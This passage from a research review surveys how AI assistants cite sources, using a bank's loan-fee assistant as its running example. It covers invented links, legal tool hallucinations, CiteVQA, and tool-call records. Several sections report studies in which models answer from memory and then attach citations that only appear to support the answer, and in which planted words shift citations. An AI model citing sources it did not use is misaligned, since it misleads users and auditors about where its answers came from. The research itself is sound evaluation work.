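Two of the ten systems were *deep research agents*, which search in many steps and then write a long report with citations. Together they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary search models. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of their links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models. The product seems to have mattered more than the type of system. The developers have since replaced all of these models.

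For four of OpenAI's search models, every dead link counted as invented rather than stale. If the models had copied all their links from search results, some should have led to pages that had since disappeared. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models were not taking their links from the search results, but they could not see inside the systems and had only 300 to 400 links to test for each model.

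Dead links are easy to remove. When Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a link checker and let them correct their answers, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. For GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated requests, but most of those worked in an ordinary browser. A bank can check citations more easily, since each one should point to a passage in its own collection and the software can reject any that does not.

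A working link may lead to a page that has nothing to do with the statement it is meant to support. Deep research agents make this harder to check because they may open a hundred pages before they write. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that the agents' records often show what an agent did but not which source backs which claim, and proposes storing a link from each main claim to its evidence. When several agents share the work, a citation can go wrong at any step, and *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tries to identify the agent that made the mistake.

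### Search, medicine and news

In 2023, Liu and colleagues audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, using 1,450 questions for each. On average, citations fully backed 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. YouChat lowered the first average considerably, with only 11.1% of its sentences fully backed, compared with an average of 65% for the other three. All four were early products, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

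One finding from that audit may have held up better. Bing Chat had the highest citation precision of the four systems, at 89.5%, but raters found its answers the least useful. YouChat had the lowest precision and the highest usefulness ratings. Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern to systems copying text from their sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, which matched the cited pages closely but did not answer the question. Four systems are too few to establish a general trade-off, but the example shows that a firm could raise its citation scores by making its assistant less helpful.

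In the full SourceCheckup study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 medical questions to seven LLMs and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

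The last two figures describe the same answers, and a vendor could quote either one. A single unsupported statement makes the whole answer fail, so long answers fail more often. If each statement had a 70% chance of being supported, regardless of the others, an answer with five statements would be fully supported 17% of the time (0.7⁵). About half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, which suggests that its unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. If so, a bank could look for the kinds of question that produce those answers and send them to a person.

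*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) coordinated with the BBC, also counted whole answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU and BBC report significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. Such problems affected 72% of Gemini's answers and under 25% of each other assistant's. If all four assistants gave about the same number of answers, the average for the other three was roughly 17%.

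These rates differ from citation precision because an answer with no source could count as a failure. In its press release, EBU (2025) describes the sourcing problems as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. The assessors may also have been stricter than ordinary readers, since they worked for the kind of organization that is harmed when an assistant attributes a false claim to it. But strictness alone can't explain why Gemini did so much worse than the other assistants. The same release puts the rate of major accuracy problems, including outdated information, at 20%, well below the rate for sourcing problems.

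### Pointing to the right place in a document

A citation to a forty-page PDF does little to help a customer check one percentage. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can point to the exact paragraph, table or figure. The benchmark has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, averaging 40.6 pages each. Models usually received the pages as images. For each part of an answer, they had to name the page and give the coordinates of a box around the evidence.

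Models also produced the questions and the answer key. One model collected the relevant passages from a document and wrote a question about them. Another then tried to answer the question with one passage hidden at a time, and if it failed, that passage counted as crucial. Ma and colleagues discarded questions that a model could answer without seeing the document, which makes a model less likely to score well by relying on what it learned in training. Experts who reviewed 200 of the resulting items rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average.

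A model gets credit for a question only if both the answer and the citation pass. The answer passes if an LLM judge gives it at least 4 out of 5. The citation passes if the judge gives it at least 4 out of 5 for relevance, or if the model's boxes match at least 60% of the crucial passages. Two boxes match if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. Because a high relevance score is enough for the citation to pass, a model that cites a second copy of the same fact can still get credit.

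The best of the 20 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, passed on 76.0% of the questions. GPT-5.4 passed on 59.0%, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, on 22.5%. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* contrasts GPT-5.4's 59.0 with its 87.1 for answers alone, as Ma and colleagues do. The 87.1 is an average mark rescaled to 100 and the 59.0 is a share of questions, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of questions on which GPT-5.4 gave a correct answer with a bad citation. For example, a model that earned 4 out of 5 for every answer would average 80 but pass the answer test on every question.

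Ma and colleagues sorted the failed questions by cause and found that, depending on the model, 35% to 52% of failures came from citing the wrong page or the wrong item on the page. Only 1% to 5% came from a box that was slightly off. GPT-5.4 found 83.4% of the pages that held crucial evidence, and Qwen3-VL-235B found 57.8%.

Some features of the test make the rankings less certain. Qwen3-VL-235B was both one of the models tested and the main judge. Ma and colleagues compared its marks with those of experts on 200 answers, and the averages differed by at most 0.16 points out of 5. Averages can match even when the judge and the experts disagree about many individual answers, so this is weaker evidence than the 88% agreement for SourceCheckup. The open models also received smaller page images than the leading closed models. Halving the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B lowered its score from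 22.5 to 11.8, so image size may explain part of the gap between open and closed models.

The instruction to give coordinates mattered even more. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, ran six open models on 719 of the CiteVQA questions, first with coordinates as before and then with word-for-word quotations of the evidence, which separate software matched to the most similar part of the page. The answers were about equally good, but 82% to 97% of the correct ones lacked a proper citation when the models gave coordinates, compared with 39% to 65% when they quoted.

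So the models could often identify the passage they needed but not give its position in numbers. A bank can therefore ask its model for quotations and have software find their positions. The failure rate is still high, but the models tested were fairly small, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and the experiment does not show how much GPT-5.4 would gain from the same change. Training also helped. After Liu, Zhang and Xiao rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for quoting better evidence, the share of its correct answers without a proper citation fell to 28.4%.

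### When the source backs a wrong answer

A system can have perfect citation recall and precision and still give a wrong answer. The bank's assistant would score 100% on both if it took the 2% fee from the outdated policy and cited that policy after every sentence. Liu and colleagues make the general point in their 2023 audit. They measured whether a reader can check a statement against its source and did not try to judge whether the statement was true.

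Lawyers often face this problem because a court decision stays in the database after a higher court has overruled it. Computer scientists usually call an answer *grounded* if it agrees with the documents that the system retrieved. Magesh and colleagues therefore also require those documents to be the law that governs the question. They call a correct answer *misgrounded* if it misreads its source or cites one that does not apply, and they count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded.

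They wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the tests, so that nobody could suspect them of choosing questions that made the tools fail. In the spring of 2024 they put the questions to three commercial tools that retrieve legal documents:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | about 33% |
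| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

*Incomplete* answers are refusals and correct answers that cite no source for their key claims. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more than Lexis+ AI overall, but only because it so often gave no usable answer. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a false statement. About a third of the questions concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, where such tools are likely to perform poorly, but hallucination rates were only slightly lower for general research questions, including some from bar exams.

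Checking that each link leads to a real case would miss mistakes like these. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court had decided. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from one case as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. In another answer, the cited case was real and still valid, but the model had relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had since overturned. A lawyer who opened that link would have found the legal standard in the text and no warning next to the case.

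LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues reply that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also meet that standard, even when the case was irrelevant to the question.

Filtering outdated sources out of the citations alone can make the problem worse, because the answer may still rely on a source the reader can't see. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, and its tool sometimes stated a rule from such a case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out the flagged cases. If so, the statements most likely to be false were the ones without a source. A bank that hides its old policies only from the citation step could have the same problem. To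 avoid it, the bank would have to remove those policies before the model reads them.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have had more than two years to improve these products, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the tests, so the rates may no longer be current. The same kinds of mistake probably still occur, because they come from treating a document as relevant when its text is similar to the question.

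*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper about health information, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the person asking. Displaying links shows at most that the sources exist. In the paper, adequacy depends on how recent a source is, which population it covers and what authority stands behind it. For the customer with the loan, that means checking that the paragraph is in force today, covers her type of loan and comes from the bank's policy department rather than an old training slide.

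Source documents change quickly, even in a research dataset. Liu, Zhang and Xiao could verify only 719 of the 987 CiteVQA questions about single documents. Some of the PDFs had gone offline, and others no longer matched the version that Ma and colleagues had used, although the two papers appeared about two months apart. If a bank stores only a link with each answer, the link may open a different text a year later. The bank needs to keep a copy of the cited passage, or at least a version number it can use to retrieve one.

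### Evidence on company documents

There is least evidence about the kind of system a bank would run, because none of the audits above tested an assistant on a company's internal files. The legal study comes closest, because professionals pay for the tools it tested and the publishers maintain the document collections. CiteVQA includes financial documents and questions modelled on the ones financial analysts ask, but its PDFs come from a crawl of the public web. Company files contain drafts, near-identical versions and abbreviations that only the staff understand, and a model is unlikely to have seen any of them in training.

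A bank's assistant might do better or worse than a search engine. It might do better because its questions are narrow, and many can be answered from a single paragraph. In the 2023 audit, recall was 63.4% for factual questions with a short answer in Wikipedia and 44.3% for essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. A question about a repayment fee is much more like the first kind. But the assistant might do worse because a bank may have one correct paragraph among ten outdated ones, while a search engine can usually find several pages that state the same fact.

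A bank cannot settle this by borrowing a percentage from medicine or law, but it can measure its own system at modest cost. Suppose its reviewers draw one statement at random from each of 200 answers and find that the cited passages fully back 170 of them, or 85%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05

so the true rate probably lies between 80% and 90%. At four minutes per statement, the work takes about 13 hours. The reviewers would have to record separately whether each cited document was in force on the day of the answer. Otherwise a fee of 720 with a link to the old policy would count among the 170.

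## Did the model use the source it cites?

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also affected what the model wrote. A reviewer who compares statements with passages checks only the support. A bank could therefore find that the cited passages support 85% of its assistant's statements and still not know whether the assistant took any of the statements from those passages.

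Their example shows why that effect is hard to see. Someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and gives it two documents. Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites document 1. If it took the answer from document 1, the citation is faithful. But it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a document that matched, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*. The customer sees the same answer and citation either way. She could notice a problem only if the model cited document 2, which mentions Berlin but doesn't state that it is the capital.

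Wallat and colleagues suspect that a model finds such support in a shallow way, for instance by matching words. They argue that when a faithful model answers from parametric memory, it should say so or leave out the citation.

Since nobody can observe the causal effect directly, they derive two testable consequences. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should no longer make the same statement with the same citation. If someone adds irrelevant text to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. A citation that fails either test is unfaithful, but one that passes both may still be unfaithful.

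### Pasting words into the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the test with irrelevant text on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that Wikipedia pages answer. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
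2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to another document.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered document in its context.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that phrase.

The pasted phrase is not a statement of fact on its own. In the loan case, the equivalent would be adding "fee of 1%" to the end of a page about branch opening hours. A model that cites documents for the information they contain would have no basis for citing that page.

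When the phrase went into a random document, Command R+ cited that document in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. The rate was 57% for documents that counted as relevant but that the first answer had not cited, and 55% for documents that the first answer had cited for something else. These percentages cover only the cases where the old phrase reappeared in the new answer, which were 63% to 70% of the total. If the remaining cases were included and counted as not citing the altered document, the 12% would fall to about 9% and the 57% to between 36% and 40%.

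The way Command R+ writes its answers may have raised these rates. Cohere's template has the model pick the documents to cite, write the answer without citations, and then rewrite it with citations. The model can therefore add citations by matching words in the finished answer to the documents.

The test also can't show where the answer came from. Command R+ may have taken the fact from one passage and then cited another that contained the same words. That citation would be unfaithful, but the answer would still depend on the documents. For a bank, this is a much smaller problem than an assistant that ignores the policy and quotes a fee from memory.

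Later writers have sometimes treated the 57% as a general rate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, reports that models in current systems answer from parametric memory and add the source afterwards for up to 57% of citations. The abstract by Wallat and colleagues can be read that way, since it also refers to "up to 57% of the citations". But they measured how often one model from 2024 cited a document after they had added words to it that were meant to prompt a citation. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited and that the test assumes the added words don't change how the model produces its answer.

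### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They told the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation and planted four consecutive words from the sentence instead of a short phrase.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its context.

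A raw count of such cases can mislead, because a model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which it does so:

Attr = P( cite | planted ) − P( cite | control )

The first term is the share of cases in which the model cites the passage with the planted words in it. The second is the share in which it cites the passage when everything else is the same but the words are missing. On Natural Questions, the results were:

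| Where the words went | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage that the first answer did not cite | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 points |
| A passage from a different question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 points |
| A passage that the first answer cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 points |

For uncited passages, Khan and Bhuyan could work out the control result without running the control. Their model always chose the most probable next token, so with the planted words removed it would write its original answer again. They had picked each passage because that answer did not cite it for the sentence in question, so the control result has to be zero, and the full 14.0% is an effect of the planted words.

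The first answer already cited the passages in the last row, so without the planted words the model cites them every time. Reported alone, the raw rate of 58 of 69, or 84%, would misleadingly suggest that the model almost always follows the words. That rate counts a citation anywhere in the answer. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence the words came from, the rate was 9 of 69, or 13.0%, and the control rate was zero.

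This casts some doubt on the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for documents already cited for something else. They tried to match each citation to the old phrase, so they probably avoided the crudest form of the mistake, but they did not run a version without the planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan also object to leaving out the cases where the planted words do not reappear in the answer, so they scored every case. In their data, those words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted anything, because the model had written them the first time.

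The two studies do not show that the true rate is 14% rather than 57%. The control does not explain the gap, since it is zero for uncited passages and would presumably be close to zero for Command R+ as well. The choice of cases explains part of the gap, but counting all cases still leaves Command R+ at 36% or more. The rest could come from the model, the retrieval method, the length of the planted text or the citation format, which I suspect matters a great deal.

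Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could cite the altered document alongside the right one. Qwen2.5-7B could cite the wrong source only in place of the right one.

The rate also varied between question sets. With uncited passages, it was 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, two other sets based on Wikipedia, but 2.9% on RAGTruth, whose passages are web text. RAGTruth's answers are also longer, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains the lower rate. They summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, which fits two of the three sets. Even for those two, that figure is the share of citations that moved after someone planted words, not the share that are unfaithful in ordinary use.

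Khan and Bhuyan also question what the test measures, because a model that cites the passage once the words are in it might just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explains the citation. The explanation seems weak in the Joker case, because "Heath Ledger plays the" stops before the character's name. It would be stronger if the four words stated the whole fact.

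Phrases like the planted one occur naturally in many places in a bank's files. A table of contents, a complaint form and an old training slide may all include the words "early repayment fee" without giving the current terms. A model that cites by matching words could link the customer to any of them.

### Does training for correct answers help?

Developers now train search agents by reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. Learning to find better evidence might also make an agent more likely to cite the evidence it used. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model. On Natural Questions, the agents followed the planted words in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of cases, compared with 14.0% for the original model.

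None of the agents did significantly better than the original on any of the four sets of questions. R-Search did significantly worse on RAGTruth, at 5.9% compared with 2.9%, although the difference was not significant under two other ways of running or scoring the test. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, so it probably would have missed an improvement of two or three points.

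The result makes sense because the reward does not depend on whether a citation points to the passage the model used. But the experiment gave every model the same five passages, while the agents had learned to run their own searches over several turns. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The agents might cite differently when they run their own searches.

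Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute, since it needs no second model as judge. But it might only teach the model to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, so developers would need a different test to find out whether its citations had become more faithful.

### Changing a fact in the right passage

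Changing the policy is a more direct test of whether the bank's assistant uses it. If the paragraph now sets the fee at 1.5% and the assistant still answers 1%, the figure did not come from the paragraph. Abbas and colleagues used such substitutions in their comparison of attribution methods, and also to estimate how often models answer from memory when a document in the context gives a different answer.

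When the models replaced a figure from the passages with one from memory, it was usually a year. For example, one question was who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, and the passages dated the film to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct year, 1977, but cited three of those passages. In most cases, the models followed the passages. The share of figures that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

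These rates depend on how far the new figure is from the old one. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original year 4.6% of the time when Abbas and colleagues changed it by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they changed it by 120 to 200 years. They acknowledge that rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the small changes are a better test of faithfulness. Small changes are also more realistic for a bank, where a fee is more likely to go from 1% to 1.5% than to 40%.

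The four larger models cited a source for 89% to 100% of the figures they gave from memory, about the same share as for figures they took from the passages. A customer therefore can't take a citation as a sign that the assistant looked the figure up.

Automatic support checks did not detect these cases either. Abbas and colleagues tried four entailment models, and none reliably distinguished between answers from memory and answers that followed the passages. They attribute this to the answering model picking a citation that agrees with what it has written from memory. That may well happen in ordinary use, but it can't explain this experiment, because they had removed the original figure from every passage, so the cited text contradicted the answer.

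A much simpler check, searching the cited passage for the figure in the answer, would have worked. For Qwen2.5-7B, the passage contained the figure in none of the 35 answers from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited answers that followed the passages. A bank can automate this search, but the search can't verify a calculated figure like the 360 or detect an answer from memory that happens to agree with the policy.

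Anyone who repeats the experiment has to replace every copy of the figure. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages' text but not their titles, so a model could still read the year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. In a bank's files, the old fee may remain in a leaflet, a heading or a worked example.

Their results also suggest which answers are most likely to come from memory instead of the passages. When Qwen2.5-7B could produce the figure without any passages, it answered from memory 13.2% of the time, compared with 2.9% when it could not. A model can't have learned an unpublished fee in training, but it may well have learned that 1% is common. The bank should therefore worry most about terms that used to match the market and no longer do.

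### Looking inside a model as it cites

Planting and substitution only compare what goes into a model with what comes out. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether it adds a citation. They used *activation patching*, which copies internal values (activations) from one run of a model into another to see which change its behaviour.

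They asked the model for the capital of Uganda twice. In the first run, the document said that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and in the second it stated an unrelated fact of the same form. Their instructions told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. After "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model should therefore open a bracket for a citation in the first run and write a full stop in the second. Van Dort and Heuss measured how strongly it preferred the bracket to the full stop. They then copied the activations of one component from the first run into the second and measured the preference again:

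score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Suppose the preference is +3 with the relevant document and −5 with the irrelevant one, and copying one component raises the −5 to −3. The score is (−3 + 5) / (3 + 5) = 0.25, so that component restores a quarter of the difference. The researchers also copied in the other direction to see which components are necessary for the model to cite at all.

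Many components had to work together to produce the citations, so disrupting one could greatly reduce the model's preference for citing, while restoring one usually recovered little of it. For example, replacing the activations of one attention head in the sixteenth layer removed more than 60% of the preference.

When the name "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, the model's activations at "Uganda" in the question seemed to record the match. Swapping the activations at that one word between runs was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They reason that the answer should have been central if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. They conclude that citing may depend on a shallow match between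 names and run in parallel with answering.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so matching the name was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A document about Uganda that did not mention its capital would have been a harder test. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not establish how far answering and citing use the same components.

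They then tried to control the citations by scaling the outputs of the components they had found. Multiplying the outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90% of the missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying the outputs of a selected set by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. This is good evidence that the components affect citing. It also suggests that whether a citation appears can change without much change in the answer.

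On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, but the model still failed almost every time. The share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%, so the components probably do more than place citations. These results come from one small model, and the detailed analysis covers only questions about a single fact with a single document, so they don't establish how a larger model cites a forty-page policy.

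### Evidence from newer models

The planting, substitution and patching experiments all used open models from 2024 or 2025. Evidence about newer models is less direct. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) studied how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chooses between two sources that support the same fact. The model searched the web, and the researchers saved the entire conversation. They then rewrote one source, either as continuous prose or with headings and lists, and had the model write its final answer again.

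The version with headings and lists received about half a citation more per answer, and the competing source lost almost no citations. The rewrite did not reliably change whether the model cited the source at all. A document's layout can affect how much credit it gets even when the facts stay the same. Selvam and Ghosh point out that they measured visible credit, not reliance, so GPT-5.4 may have cited the structured version more because it relied on that version more.

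They also had GPT-5.4 repeat answers with nothing changed, and 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a source came out differently. Khan and Bhuyan could assume that citations in their main control would never change, because their model always repeated itself exactly. But in a planting test on a model like GPT-5.4, the tester has to run the unaltered version several times and subtract the rate at which citations change by chance.

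*MuninAI* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for a system that answers research questions from a collection of papers. The test removed the source paper for each question the system had answered correctly. The system then declined to answer 87.5% of these questions when running on Qwen3.6, 88.9% on Qwen3.8 and 80.0% on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, so it was not answering everything from memory. But it has an explicit procedure for questions whose source is missing, so the refusals partly show that this procedure works. A model could still take a figure from memory after finding a relevant paper.

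*ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited the right two documents. Deleting the ten retrieved documents one at a time showed that one of the cited documents had little influence, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a response can get a perfect score for citation support even when a cited document had little influence on it and uncited documents affected it.

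A bank can test its own model, even a closed one that it rents, because planting and substitution only require changing the documents and reading the answers. The bank could put a false fee in a test copy of its files and ask about it in 200 different ways. If no answer gives the old fee, the model probably gives it for fewer than 3 / 200 = 1.5% of such questions, by a common rule of thumb for tests without failures.

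### Does it matter if the source supports the answer?

Someone might reply that a supporting source is enough, whether or not the model used it. Lawyers often remember a rule first and look up the case afterwards, and nobody considers the brief worse for it. If the customer can read the policy paragraph and do the calculation herself, it doesn't matter to her where the model got the 1%.

This seems right for a single answer that a competent reader checks. It also weakens one argument for caring about faithfulness. Khan and Bhuyan say that a reader who opened the cartoon passage would find the claim's wording there and be reassured. But the passage doesn't say who plays the Joker in the film, so a good check of whether it supports the claim would reject the citation.

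The comparison with the lawyer assumes that she would rewrite the brief if the case she looked up didn't match what she had written. In the substitution experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 35 times, and each time it cited a passage whose figure differed from its answer. Adding a source after answering is harmless only if someone or something checks the answer against it.

Many readers can't make that comparison. Suppose the policy allows 10% free "in any period of twelve months", and the assistant says that the allowance renews every January, as it does at many banks. A customer who opens the paragraph may not notice the mismatch. She will probably trust the answer because the assistant seems to have looked it up. If it answered from memory, the answer is only as reliable as that memory, however authoritative the policy is. Van Dort and Heuss worry most about such readers, who depend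 on an AI system for specialist information and lack the expertise to check its sources. Wallat and colleagues make a similar point about law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a model's prior beliefs can affect how it reads them.

An expert could check the support for the customer, which would make faithfulness matter less for that answer. But the bank also needs to know how the assistant will answer after the documents change. Suppose reviewers check 200 answers in March and find every one supported. In April the bank cuts the fee from 1% to 0.5%. If the assistant had been taking the fee from the policy, its answers will change too. If it had been producing the 1% from memory, it will keep giving 1% and may cite the new paragraph. The March answers would be the same in both cases, so the review could not have revealed the problem.

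*The Deterministic Horizon* applies this idea to an assistant that decides whether a company complies with regulations. It counts a citation of a paragraph as valid only if removing the paragraph changes the decision. This test can reject a citation of a paragraph the assistant used if another document repeats that paragraph. But the principle is sound, because the company expects the assistant's decisions to follow the rules when the rules change.

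*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are least likely to follow a document when the fact changes over time or is disputed. These traits predicted resistance to the document better than how well known the fact was. Banks put fees and interest rates in documents because they change often, so the finding gives the bank some reason for concern.

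How far models follow documents also depends on the evidence and the task. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 experiment in which models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time with a 2024 experiment in which they followed a fluently written false document 96% of the time. It also reports that following documents too readily can cause errors: on tasks that call for the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible contradiction.

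Faithfulness does not make an answer true either. When Abbas and colleagues changed the date of the first iPhone in the passages to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967 and cited them, so its citation was faithful but its answer was wrong. The largest Qwen model responded more usefully in about a quarter of cases. It gave the figure from the passages, but also gave the one it remembered and added that the source looked wrong. If a typo changed the bank's 1% fee to 10% in its policy, an assistant that quoted the policy and questioned the figure would help the bank more than one that silently corrected it.

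## How does a model hand a calculation or a rule to deterministic software?

Finding out whether the bank's assistant got the 1% from the policy requires experiments, but anyone can rerun the calculator's part of the answer. Firms therefore try to move parts of an answer from the model to deterministic software such as the calculator. How much the software's output explains the answer depends on where its formula and numbers come from.

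### One tool call from start to finish

In the loan example, the work passes back and forth between the model and ordinary software:

| Step | Done by | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the tool | the bank's developers | "Calculator: evaluates lines of arithmetic in order" |
| Write the call | the model | free = 0.10 × 240000; excess = 60000 − free; fee = 0.01 × excess |
| Run it | the calculator | 24,000; 36,000; 360 |
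| Return the result | the surrounding software | puts "fee = 360" into the context |
| Write the answer | the model | "Repaying 60,000 now would cost you 360." |

The developers write the description once, and the system puts it into the context with each question. The surrounding software checks the form of the model's call before it runs the calculator. It would reject a call with a missing number but accept one with 2% in place of 1%. The model also writes the last sentence, so the 360 that the customer reads is the model's copy of the calculator's result.

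The developers could offer a narrower tool that takes only the balance and the repayment and has the two percentages built in. The model could not then get the percentages or the formula wrong, and the policy department could update the fee in one place. But someone would have to build and maintain a tool for every rule.

### What an auditor needs to repeat the calculation

The calculator's tool record needs only the tool's name and version, the three lines, the three results, the time, and an identifier that links them to the customer's answer. The version matters because a later one may round differently.

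Tools that read stored data need a longer record. Suppose the assistant gets the 240,000 from a database. If the customer then makes a payment, an auditor who runs the same query a month later will get a smaller balance. The bank has to store the value the original query returned, or keep a copy of the data as it stood when the assistant ran the query.

In *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026) built a rule-based investment planner that shows what full repeatability requires. Its recommendations depend only on the investor's holdings, company data, the available cash and the policy version. The program draws no random numbers and breaks ties by ticker symbol. A test runs it twice on the same inputs and checks that the outputs match byte for byte. The saved input includes the table that assigns each share to a theme, so reclassifying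 a share leaves a trace.

They also store each language model's prompt, raw response and parsed answer, along with the reason the response ended. The last item matters because an early limit of 500 tokens cut off one model's responses, and the scoring program counted them as refusals to recommend anything. Unlike the planner, which gives the same recommendation when rerun, a language model may give a different one from the same stored prompt.

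In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, Ahuja (2026) proposes that reviewers in investment banking be able to inspect an answer's inputs, retrieval steps, deterministic computations and model calls. The paper's working rule is "predict with the LLM, calculate with code, decide with the human".

A complete tool record explains one step of the answer, which an auditor can write as

output = *f* (inputs, stored data, version)

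where *f* is the tool. This explanation is complete for that one step, but it begins with the inputs, so it doesn't cover why the model sent 0.01 and 60,000.

A firm can make *f* cover more of the answer by leaving less to the model:

| Arrangement | Who provides the formula or rule | Who provides the inputs | Does a model run for each answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model calls tools when it chooses | the model or the tool's developers | the model | yes |
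| The model writes a program | the model, each time | the model | yes |
| The model picks out facts for a rules engine | the firm, in advance | the model | yes |
| A model drafts rules that run without it | a model, in advance, subject to tests | a database or form | no |

### When the model decides what to calculate

In *VERAFI* (2025), Akinfaderin and Subramanian of Amazon Web Services gave Claude Sonnet 4 a calculator, a Python environment and web search to answer questions about companies' financial reports. They describe how it calculates a company's return on assets. The model finds the net income and total assets in the retrieved pages, writes a Python command to divide the first by the second, and puts the result into its answer. The model decides when to use a tool and may answer without one.

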